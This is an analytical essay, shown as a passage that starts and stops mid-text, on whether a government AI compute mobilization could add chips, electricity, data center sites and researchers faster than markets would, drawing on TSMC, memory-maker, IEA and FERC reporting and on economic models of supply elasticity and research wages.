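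A national project could afford the power plants, but connecting enough power in time would be harder. Berg and Ho put the cost of the plants at about $8 billion, and even two and a half times that would be small compared with a year's budget for chips. If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) continue, the largest single system will need 9 gigawatts in 2030. A national project would have to connect about twice as much at one location, more than two years earlier.

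Growth in the largest sites supports a similar conclusion. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single data center has doubled every seven months since 2024, when it was about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If this continues, the first site with 27 million H100-equivalents will open around the middle of 2029. A government project that opened one by the end of 2027 would be about a year and a half ahead of that trend, but it would do so by reallocating chips and electricity on a larger scale than Berg and Ho estimated.

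The year they attribute to consolidation holds up better after the correction. Companies already have to find power for the chips they install, so a government could pool those chips without moving them. The project would then depend on how well one training run works across many distant sites.

### What else could hold the project back?

No detailed published reply to the estimate seems to have appeared, but Berg and Ho raised several objections themselves. A war over Taiwan might lead a government to launch such a project, but it might also leave Nvidia unable to deliver the chips. The danger is considerable because almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging, a late stage of manufacturing, in Taiwan, as 何 notes. Berg and Ho add that a war could make a government push harder. The government could still pool the chips already in the country, a much larger stock than when they wrote.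 But the stock would largely stop growing, and the estimate depends on growth through the end of 2027.

They also acknowledged leaving out the effect of a large new buyer on prices. Private demand has since pushed prices up without any national project, so a government spending another $265 billion a year in this market would probably buy less than it could at the average 2026 price.

Their remaining objection is that some work has to happen in sequence. Developers usually test a new method at increasing scales before a very large run, and Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. Extra chips greatly shorten some of these steps. With 27 million H100-equivalents, a trial ten times the size of Grok 3's run would take about two days, and one a hundred times the size about three weeks. But researchers would still have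 to work out what went wrong in each trial before starting the next.

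## If a government spent more, would more chips be made?

Berg and Ho's project would spend $244 billion a year, mostly on hardware from factories that have already sold nearly everything they can make. The money would produce more chips if those factories can expand quickly; otherwise, it would mostly raise prices and take chips away from companies. Economists measure this response with supply elasticity, the percentage rise in quantity supplied when the price rises by one percent.

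### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip starts as a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory, or fab, prints circuits. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints the wafers for most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* records that in January TSMC's managers named their own wafer output, not electricity, as the main bottleneck for AI. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that the company's two newest processes, 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer, were both in short supply in September. By October, the managers expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

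How soon TSMC can make more chips depends on how much of the factory already exists. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years, including a 12-to-18-month wait for machines, and that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years. TSMC can build a new fab faster than that when it repeats a process it knows at a site it already runs. In October it announced another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026). Chief executive C.C. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new process takes five to seven years to develop, build capacity for and bring to high volume.

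TSMC's quickest option is to convert machines from older processes. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to raise 3-nanometer output by about 70%, from 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 210,000 by mid-2027, partly by converting 5-nanometer machines. Every converted machine stops making 5-nanometer wafers, however. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year.

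The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Samsung has sold its entire 2027 output and expects the memory shortage to continue in 2028, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. It considers its output effectively sold out through 2029, counting orders still under negotiation, and customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply, as 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reported.

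Memory makers can switch production lines to HBM, but each bit of HBM takes more than three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary memory, according to S&P Global (2026). So the switch shrinks the total supply of memory. Increasing the total supply requires new fabs, which Micron says are slow to arrive because of construction times, permits, energy infrastructure and a shortage of skilled trades (in AllMind's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*). In September 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from a new fab in Idaho in the second half of 2027, and extra capacity from a second fab only after 2028.

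Another plant then joins the processor and the memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. In July Wei told analysts that packaging capacity was tight enough to limit his customers' growth, and he welcomed competitors who might take on some of the work. 정 reports that TSMC is considering a target of 260,000 packaged wafers a month by the end of 2028.

Finally, server makers combine the packaged chips with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. This assembly is the easiest step to expand, although the parts shortages that TrendForce describes still raise its cost. Epoch AI estimates that buyers of tens of thousands of AI chips wait about half a year for them.

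The scarcest of these steps limits the number of finished chips, so a government that doubled packaging capacity without more HBM would get idle packaging lines. Chip designers have some room to adapt. SK Hynix reports that some customers plan to use stacks of eight memory layers instead of twelve so they can build more AI processors from the same amount of memory.

### What would another $244 billion buy in one year?

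A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose the quantity of chips supplied, Q, varies as the price, P, raised to the power e, where e is the supply elasticity. Total spending, S, is price times quantity, so the price is S/Q. Substituting that into the supply relation gives

Q ∝ (S/Q)^e, so Q ∝ S^(e/(1+e)) and P ∝ S^(1/(1+e))

Suppose also that companies keep their spending fixed in dollars. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent for quantity is one third. If a government's purchases double total spending on chips, chipmakers supply 26% more chips at a 59% higher price. Companies buy 37% fewer chips with the same budgets. For every 100 chips that companies used to buy, the government gets 63, of which 26 are new and 37 would otherwise have gone to companies.

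A more realistic case adds Berg and Ho's $244 billion to the $957 billion that the nine largest cloud companies are spending in 2026, an increase of about 25%. The table shows how long it would take to add the extra chips at threefold yearly growth.

| Supply elasticity | Extra chips | Price rise | Change in private purchases | Months gained if the whole stock grew this much | Months gained, allowing for chips already sold |
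|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | −20% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 23% | −19% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 16% | −14% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | −11% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 16% | 8% | −7% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 25% | 0% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The times in the fifth column are upper bounds, because the government adds only to one year's output, which is part of the world's total stock of chips. If customers buy 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and cumulative sales reach 52 million, 8% more output is about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the stock. That would put the world about two weeks ahead of where it would otherwise be. Even if chipmakers could expand without limit at today's price, the gain would be about seven weeks.

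These figures may be somewhat too low, because part of the $957 billion pays for things other than AI hardware. If we compare only hardware, the project would add $195 billion to the $479 billion that buyers are spending on AI servers. That would bring 12% more chips at an elasticity of 0.5, and 41% more with unlimited supply. Once we account for the existing stock, the gain would be about three and a half weeks in the first case and two and a half months in the second.

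Companies might also raise their budgets to keep their place in line. Chipmakers would respond to the higher spending by making a few more chips, but the price would rise further and the government would get fewer chips for its money.

### How strongly does supply respond to price?

Over a single year, memory supply seems to respond much less than an elasticity of 0.5 implies. Micron's quarterly revenue was almost five times as high in the summer of 2026 as a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), and rising prices pushed its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) to 87%. SK Hynix expects the industry to supply about 25% more DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM and in ordinary servers, in 2027. If Micron's shipments grew by the same 25% over the past year, its average price rose 3.8-fold, which implies an elasticity of about 0.17. This estimate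 is probably still too high, because memory makers fit more bits onto each wafer every year regardless of price.

TSMC hardly uses price to ration its wafers. Wei told analysts that he would like to charge four or five times as much but that his customers couldn't survive it, so TSMC itself decides who gets wafers. A government with $244 billion to spend would therefore have to persuade TSMC to favor its orders rather than simply outbid Nvidia.

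AI companies can also get chips from production that would have served phones and personal computers. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that the unit selling memory for consumer devices was the only part of Micron to ship less in its latest quarter. This shift makes the supply of chips to AI more elastic than chip supply as a whole, but there is less and less production left to divert. High-performance computing, which includes AI, already brings in 68% of TSMC's revenue, and smartphones bring in 21%. If TSMC could switch all its smartphone production to high-performance computing, its high-performance computing sales would rise by less than a third.

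### Why haven't record profits ended the shortage?

An obvious objection to any subsidy is that chipmakers already have strong reasons to expand, and SK Hynix, Samsung and TSMC don't need public money to pay for a fab. SK Hynix's operating profit was 80% of its revenue in the third quarter (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). It earned about 181 trillion won in operating profit from January to September and plans to spend at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) on capacity over the full year. Samsung's chip division earned more in the third quarter than it will invest in all of 2026. TSMC holds $126 billion in cash and securities, about two years of its current capital budget.

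Part of the explanation is that chipmakers are expanding but their new factories have yet to open. SK Hynix will raise its investment substantially in 2027. Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second, and most of the increase will go on buildings. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* reports a shortage of chipmaking machines. If chipmakers are already building as fast as they can get machines, a government that pays for more factories will mostly raise the machines' price.

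Chipmakers are also cautious, because an empty fab is very expensive. Wei said he believes each customer's forecast but not the total, and TSMC sends staff to check whether customers' data centers are going up. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, reported that SK Hynix is building the shells of new fabs early but will open their cleanrooms in phases and install machines as demand requires. By late October, investors' fears of a slowdown in AI spending had cut SK Hynix's share price by half from its mid-year peak. With only three large memory makers, each has a reason not to build so much that prices collapse.

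Public money can do more about chipmakers' caution than about slow construction. For example, a government could pay SK Hynix to equip each of its planned cleanrooms as soon as the shell is ready. Epoch AI suggests that massive spending in advance could also shorten lead times. It cites xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, which took 122 days to build instead of the usual one to two years, but concedes that there is little evidence on how much time extra spending can save. A data center is also much simpler than a fab, and xAI could fill Colossus with chips that TSMC already knew how to make.

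### How could public money add chips over several years?

A government would increase chip production more by paying for factories than by buying chips. TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division together plan to invest about $150 billion in 2026, less than a sixth of what the nine cloud companies are spending. Adding one year of Berg and Ho's budget would more than double that investment. The chipmakers could not spend that much at once, because their suppliers also have lead times. ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, announced in July that it would expand its capacity for 2028.

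The government would also have to act before customers placed the orders, or it would pay for fabs that chipmakers were about to build anyway.

Purchase guarantees are a cheaper tool because the government pays only if private demand fails. Suppose a new fab costs $20 billion and will earn $30 billion over its life if demand for AI stays strong, but only $5 billion if demand collapses. A chipmaker that only needs to cover its costs will build if it sees at least a 60% chance of strong demand. If a government promises to buy enough chips to raise earnings in the bad case to $15 billion, the chipmaker will build if that chance is at least one in three.

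So this guarantee adds a fab only when the chipmaker's estimate lies between 33% and 60%. A chipmaker that is 80% confident builds either way, so the guarantee adds no chips and costs the government $2 billion on average (a 20% chance of paying $10 billion).

Large customers have already given chipmakers guarantees of this type. By the end of September Micron had signed 26 take-or-pay contracts, which oblige customers to pay for agreed volumes even if they don't take them. Some run to 2031, and customers have backed the contracts with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits, as 鲍 reported in *美光电话会* (2026). The figure in June was $22 billion, according to S&P Global. SK Hynix has similar agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years. Micron's finance chief attributed its higher construction spending to the certainty such contracts provide, which is good evidence that purchase guarantees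 get fabs built. But a public guarantee for the same years would often duplicate a private one.

A government could still guarantee demand that private contracts don't cover. SK Hynix's contracts cover just over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and it plans to keep the share near that level. Few private contracts run past 2031, although a fab can operate for decades. A public guarantee would also be more reliable in a slump, when many AI companies could run short of cash at the same time and try to get out of their contracts.

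If a program of this kind permanently raised the world's output of AI chips by 25%, the stock of chips would eventually be about 25% larger than otherwise. That is a lead of just under four months if compute is doubling each year, or six to seven months if it is growing by half each year. Either lead is several times the gain from spending $244 billion on chips for a single year. But most of the benefit would arrive in 2029 or later, even if spending began in 2027.

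### Did the CHIPS Act add factories?

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is the closest thing to a test of this question. It provided $39 billion for grants and other incentives for chip factories in the United States, along with a 25% tax credit that Congress raised to 35% in 2025. Most of the $8.9 billion that the government invested in Intel came from unpaid grants under the act, so counting the investment separately would count that money twice.

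TSMC's Arizona project is weak evidence that government spending leads to more chips being made. TSMC announced its first fab there in May 2020, more than two years before the CHIPS Act became law, although it already expected some public support. The government later awarded it a grant of up to $6.6 billion, which is at most about 2.5% of the $265 billion TSMC now plans to spend in Arizona. When TSMC added the latest $100 billion in July 2026, it credited both its American customers and government support, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the timetable would depend on the market.

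Wei also called government money "nice to have" and ranked technology, manufacturing and customers' trust above it. He was answering a question about subsidized competitors, including Intel, so he had a reason to play subsidies down. TSMC's accounts suggest that public support matters more for where it builds than for how much. The company expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next several years, a loss it could avoid by building in Taiwan. Grants, tax credits and political pressure help explain why it builds abroad anyway. But AI developers gain from a fab in Arizona only if TSMC would not otherwise have built the same capacity in Taiwan.

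The case that public money added capacity is stronger for Micron, at least for the years when it made its plans. Micron announced the Idaho fab in September 2022, a few weeks after the act passed, then lost more than $5 billion in its 2023 financial year as memory prices collapsed. A company losing that much might well have postponed a fab without public help. In December 2024 the government awarded Micron about $6.2 billion for its plants in Idaho and New York, and it paid Micron part of the money when the Idaho fab reached a construction milestone. The payment shows that Micron built what it had promised, but not that it would have built less without the grant.

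By 2026 a grant of that size could hardly have changed Micron's decisions. In its latest quarter Micron had $33 billion in cash left after investment, more than five times the award. It plans to return more money to shareholders from December 9, two years after it signed its agreement under the act. So a subsidy large enough to add a factory during a slump can add almost nothing during a boom.

Two companies are too few to reveal how much investment the act caused in total, but the tax credit allows a useful calculation. Every qualifying factory receives it, including those that companies would have built anyway. If the credit is a share s of the investment and raises investment by a proportion x, the public cost of each additional dollar is

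s × (1 + x) / x

If a 35% credit raises investment by a fifth, each additional dollar of investment costs the government $2.10. The credit would have to raise investment by more than about 54% for each public dollar to bring in more than a dollar of additional investment. An increase that large is plausible for the number of fabs in the United States, which had been losing ground to Asia for decades. It is much less plausible worldwide, because chipmakers are short of machines and already have more cash than they can spend on new capacity.

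## Could a government deliver electricity and sites sooner?

Companies that want electricity for AI already have strong reasons to pay for it. A one-gigawatt data center built in 2026 holds roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents and costs about $30 billion at this year's prices, including perhaps $20 billion for servers. If the owner writes off the servers over four years, a year of waiting for power wastes about $5 billion of their value. Berg and Ho's estimate for gas plants works out to about $1 billion per gigawatt, so a company could pay several times that and still gain by opening a year early. But it can't pay to override a zoning vote or a grid operator's rules. Governments write those rules, so their legal powers may matter more than their money for electricity and sites.

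### How fast is demand growing?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, projects in its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. An IEA special report from earlier in 2026, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projected 950 for 2030, so the agency's central estimate has changed little while company spending has risen sharply. This is partly because the agency thinks bottlenecks have made faster near-term growth less likely.

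Demand of 485 terawatt-hours a year averages 55 gigawatts, and 1,000 averages 114, so the projection has demand rising by about 12 gigawatts a year. At 0.86 kilowatts each, the 32 million H100-equivalents that customers are buying in 2026 would need about 28 gigawatts, or 22 if servers draw 80% of their rated power on average. Chips will do more work per watt in later years, which narrows the gap, but either the projection is too low or some of these chips will sit idle until they can get power.

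According to the IEA's November outlook, as reported by Asianet Newsable in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are limiting growth. Companies have planned far more data centers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland than the grids there can now support, and the agency expects some of them never to open. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, put the projected capacity of the 93 largest AI sites at around 50 gigawatts. That is enough to power 58 million H100-equivalents at this year's efficiency, more than chipmakers will have sold in total by the end of 2026.

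The agency also called for more investment in grids and expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for US data centers by 2030, according to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. So how soon American sites can open depends heavily on gas turbines.

### From an empty site to a running data center

A data center developer needs land, permits, a building, a grid connection and enough generation on the grid to serve the new load. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data center takes one to three years to build. Developers usually open such sites one building at a time, so part of a site can start running before the rest is finished. Crusoe planned for its campus in Abilene, Texas, to reach 1.2 gigawatts about two years after construction began. By contrast, Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, had an expected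 lead time of four to five years.

Getting power to a new data center can take years. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency said that building a new transmission line in advanced economies takes four to eight years. Dominion Energy, the utility that serves Northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that the largest new data centers there might wait up to seven years for a connection. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in 2025 that buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for large power transformers, which raise or lower the voltage between a power line and its users.

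| Step | Typical time | What mostly causes the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Land, zoning and local permits | A few months to more than a year | Rules and local politics |
| Building a very large data center | 1–3 years | Labor and equipment |
| Grid connection | 1–7 years | Rules for studies and queues, then construction of lines and substations |
| Large power plant | 2–6 years | Permits, turbines and labor |
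| Large transformers | About 2.5 years | Factory capacity |

Several of these steps can run at the same time, so the slowest one sets the opening date. Suppose permits take one year and construction another two, while the grid connection takes five years and the transformers two and a half. The building is ready after three years but waits two more for power. If the government halves the time for permits, the site still opens in year five. If it halves the wait for the grid instead, the site opens in year three. Halving the permit time as well would then save another six months. Speeding up permits any further wouldn't help, because the transformers would still take two and a half years.

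### Which delays can a government remove?

IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that suppliers of turbines, transformers and chips can't keep up with orders, and that planning offices can't keep up with applications. A government can shorten the planning delays by changing rules or hiring staff, without taking equipment from anyone else.

Grid connection is the most promising place to start. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are stuck in connection queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term. Most of that capacity would not serve AI, because the queues include solar farms, batteries and other large electricity users as well as data centers. Still,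 the estimate suggests that much of the delay comes from how operators use the existing grid.

Grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and at other times much of the system has spare capacity. Under a firm connection, a data center can draw its full load at any hour, so the utility may have to build new lines and plants before it connects the site. Under a non-firm connection, the data center agrees to cut its load or switch to its own batteries and generators when the grid is short of capacity. The utility can then connect it before finishing the upgrades.

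In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the US power system could take on 76 gigawatts of new load if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%. For a data center, that equals shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. The estimate covers generation across whole regions and leaves out bottlenecks on individual power lines, so the usable amount is smaller. But even a quarter of the 76 gigawatts, or 19 gigawatts, would roughly cover the 15 to 20 gigawatts needed under the corrected version of Berg and Ho's 7.4-gigawatt estimate.

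Grid operators also have trouble telling real projects from speculative ones. The IEA notes that developers often request a bigger connection than they will need at first and fill the building with servers gradually. Larger deposits, or a rule letting operators take back unused capacity, would move serious projects up the queue at almost no public cost.

Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA describes a supply crunch. Priority orders under the Defense Production Act could get turbines and transformers to AI sites sooner, but utilities that serve homes and factories would wait longer. Higher pay could likewise draw electricians to AI sites from other building projects. Purchase guarantees might persuade manufacturers to add production lines, but that takes years.

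### What have US measures delivered so far?

The federal government has used several of its legal powers since early 2025, but most have so far produced orders and plans and little electricity that a data center can use.

In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. These sites have ample land and, in some cases, existing power lines, and local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own land. The department aimed to have data centers operating by the end of 2027, so the sites add no capacity yet, even if they are on schedule. When they open, part of their capacity will replace what the same companies would otherwise have built on private sites.

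**Emergency orders.** The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a power plant to keep running in an emergency. The department first used this power to stop a planned retirement in May 2025, days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close. A week later it issued an order for two units at the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania. By the end of 2025 the orders covered six plants in five states, with about 4.3 gigawatts of capacity. This is the only measure with a known capacity figure, and the figure overstates the gain. One of the units, Craig 1 in Colorado, had broken down before its order arrived, and some owners might have postponed retirement anyway as demand rose. Each order also lasts at most 90 days, although the department can renew it, and no developer would commit $30 billion to a site because of a 90-day order. The plants make blackouts less likely in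 their regions, which may make grid operators more willing to accept new loads, but nobody has traced a data center's earlier opening to the orders.

**Connecting large loads.** In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to take charge of how large users connect to the transmission system. On June 18, 2026, the commission instead ordered six regional grid operators to reform their connection rules or justify them (Industrial Info Resources, *FERC to RTOs*). The orders did less than the administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). Commissioner David LaCerte warned that if the operators failed to fix the problems, the agency would dictate the solutions (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

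The operators had filed their answers by mid-November. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, proposed to study requests from large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators proposed rules for flexible loads or for users that bring their own generation. A one-year limit would help a great deal where studies now take several years, but it would not cover the time needed to build a new substation if the review finds that a site needs one. These are still proposals, so they have not yet saved any time.

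One reform has gone further. According to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, FERC has approved a non-firm service for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the central United States. Norris and colleagues' estimate depends on this kind of connection. The best available test of what rules alone can achieve will be how much sooner data centers open under this service, but there are no results yet.

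An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to simplify environmental reviews for data centers with more than 100 megawatts of new load, and for the power lines and plants that serve them. Reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, Congress limited full reviews to two years. On paper, a project that needs a full review could save two and a half years, but most of that saving comes from the 2023 law.

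Many data centers would save no time, because the act applies only when a federal agency must approve, fund or carry out some part of the project. A company building on private land with private money often needs only state and local permits. A long power line across federal land is more likely to benefit. Epoch AI adds that developers can start on permits before they have funding, which keeps some of the delay from holding up the project without any change in the law. Nobody has yet shown that the 2025 order caused any data center to open earlier.

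### Where does federal power stop?

In the US, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity markets and interstate transmission, while states regulate retail sales and local distribution and mostly decide where power plants and lines can go. A data center is a retail customer that may connect directly to an interstate transmission line, so both levels of government can claim authority over it.

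The dispute has already caused delay. PJM had planned to cut power during shortages to large users that lacked matching new generation. In October 2026, four months after telling operators to speed up, FERC rejected most of the plan. It found that the power cuts, one way of speeding up, intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

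States are using their authority more. Utility Dive reports that they are adopting large-load tariffs, which set a utility's terms for very large customers. These tariffs often require long contracts and minimum payments. Such terms can slow a project by raising its cost, but they can also bring power to serious companies sooner because speculative developers drop out of the queue.

Local voters are a harder obstacle. On November 3, 2026, they decided 41 measures to restrict data center construction in 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' reasons.

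Developers can often move to another town, so a lost vote may delay a project without ending it. But they then have to obtain land, permits and a place in the connection queue again. Congress could probably override local bans for projects it judged vital to national defense, though it would face considerable political opposition. The government could also avoid the bans without new legislation by using federal land, but a data center there would still need a grid connection, and the surrounding state might still regulate the utility that provides it. A mobilization that raised local electricity bills could also provoke more local bans, and faster federal permits would not help projects that towns refused.

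### How far can a company get around the grid?

Colossus, the Memphis data center that xAI finished in 122 days, is the best-known example of a company skipping most of these steps. xAI moved into an empty Electrolux factory, so it already had a building and an industrial site. The local grid could at first supply only a small part of the power needed for its 100,000 chips, so xAI brought in trailer-mounted gas turbines for the rest. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned utility that supplies the region, approved 150 megawatts for the site in November 2024, months after the first chips started running.

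xAI got power quickly partly by running the turbines before a dispute over their permits was settled. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 turbines at the site in the spring of 2025, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts, and said that xAI had no air permits for them. xAI maintained that temporary turbines didn't need any. In July the county health department issued a permit for 15. Residents of nearby neighborhoods, which already had some of the area's worst air, objected to the pollution, and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, threatened to sue. A government could make it legal for everyone to run turbines this way, but many more towns would then have them nearby.

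Other developers have adopted on-site gas, but it is hard to do at a larger scale. If a power plant fails, a data center on the grid can draw on hundreds of others, while an isolated site needs its own spares. The site must also handle swings in the AI servers' power use, which can exceed half of their rated load within a second. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site's demand, or 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines for a one-gigawatt data center. The extra turbines might cost about a billion dollars, a small amount compared with $20 billion for servers. But they would be hard to get, because turbines are already scarce and isolated sites use more of them per gigawatt of computing than the grid does.

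For that reason the agency doubts that on-site generation is faster for the industry as a whole. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas at data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, although developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the US projects. Most data centers would still prefer a grid connection. But the baseline should include the on-site generation that companies would build without government help. If a faster grid connection replaces turbines that a company would have installed in the same year, the government has made the electricity cheaper and cleaner without adding any compute.

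### What is a one-gigawatt site worth if it opens a year early?

If a government gets a one-gigawatt site open a year early, and its 1.2 million H100-equivalents would otherwise have sat idle that year, the gain is 1.2 million H100-equivalent-years. At 40% of their theoretical 8-bit speed, the chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁸ operations in that time, about 60 times as many as were used to train Grok 4.

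This adds only about 2% to the 52 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers will have sold worldwide by the end of 2026, or roughly a week of growth if the total triples each year. A single developer would gain more. If OpenAI's compute has grown fourfold in 2026, to about 7 million H100-equivalents, the site would put the company about six weeks ahead. Both gains last only until the date when the site would have opened anyway.

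The answer changes if chips are the tighter limit, because opening a site early adds compute-time only for the period its chips would otherwise have been switched off. If every chip for the new site would have gone straight into another data center, the early opening just moves 1.2 million H100-equivalents to a different site, and the world gains no compute-time. If a fifth of them would have sat in storage for the full year and the rest would have been running elsewhere, the gain is 240,000 H100-equivalent-years.

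xAI built Colossus in about four months, while Epoch AI considers two years typical for a project of that size. Finishing about 20 months sooner gave xAI up to 167,000 more chip-years from its 100,000 chips. But Nvidia's chips were scarce in 2024, and other customers would probably have taken most of these chips if xAI had not been ready for them.

Extra electricity has some value even when new chips are scarce. An operator with a fixed power supply has to unplug old chips to make room for more efficient new ones, while a new site lets it run both. So far this matters little, because most AI chips are still new enough to be worth running.

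Whether power or chips were the tighter limit in late 2026 is hard to say. Morales calls power grids the real bottleneck, while TSMC's managers had named their own wafers in January. The usual installation lag explains the millions of chips that customers had bought but not yet switched on at the end of 2025, so those chips don't prove a power shortage. A lengthening lag would be better evidence of one. The limits also differ by place, since one company can be short of power in Virginia while another in Texas lacks servers to fill an empty hall.

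Chips will probably remain a tighter limit than electricity or sites worldwide through 2027, because memory and advanced wafers are in short supply. DIGITIMES expected the pressure from electricity and regulation to show in 2028. If that is right, sites that a government brings forward into 2027 will mostly compete for the same chips, while sites that open in 2028 or 2029 could allow chips from new fabs to be used as soon as they arrive. Power lines, power plants and transformers take so long that a government would have to change the rules for the later sites now, while chips are still the scarcer resource.

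## Would public money bring in more researchers, or only raise their pay?

A doctorate in science or engineering takes four to eight years after a first degree, which can be longer than it takes to build a power plant. So a government that suddenly pays for more research has to rely mostly on people who are already trained, and most of them already have jobs. Economists have long disagreed about whether such money produces more research or mainly raises researchers' pay.

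### How research money can turn into higher pay

Romer (2001) points out in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* that spending on researchers equals their number multiplied by their average pay. If spending doubles and the number of researchers can't change, their average pay doubles and no more research gets done.

Goolsbee (1998) argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that a significant fraction of new US federal research money ends up as higher wages, because most research spending goes on salaries and the supply of scientists is quite inelastic. Companies that get no federal money have to pay those higher wages too, and some of them cut back their own research. Goolsbee concluded that standard estimates of how well research policy works may be 30% to 50% too high.

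Goolsbee compared federal research spending with scientists' wages in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. The analysis covered 1968 to 1994, according to Postrel's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*. Spending affected pay most in fields close to defense. Federal research spending rose by 11% relative to GDP between 1980 and 1984. Romer reports that, by Goolsbee's estimates, this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. If spending on physicists also rose by 11%, it would have paid for only about 4.5% more of them at the higher pay.

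Romer calls these data crude. The government was also buying more aircraft and missiles in those years, which could have raised engineers' pay without any change in research budgets. But the mechanism is hard to dispute, at least over a few years.

David and Hall (2000), in *Heart of Darkness*, built a simple model with a fixed number of researchers. The government hires some of them with public money, companies hire the rest, and everyone earns the same wage. That wage equals the value to a company of the last researcher it hires, so the wage rises as companies employ fewer researchers.

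Suppose there are 100,000 researchers, of whom 80,000 work for companies and 20,000 for the government. Suppose also that the wage rises by 2% for every 1% fall in the number working for companies. If the government raises its budget by 10%, the wage rises by 3.3% and about 1,300 researchers leave companies for public projects. Companies then employ 1.6% fewer researchers but spend 1.6% more on wages. An economist who looked only at spending would conclude that public money had drawn in private money, even though private research had shrunk.

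### The evidence for crowding in

The strongest evidence against Goolsbee's view comes from *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025), which found that when government-funded research in an industry rises by 10%, companies in that industry increase their own research spending by 5% to 6%.

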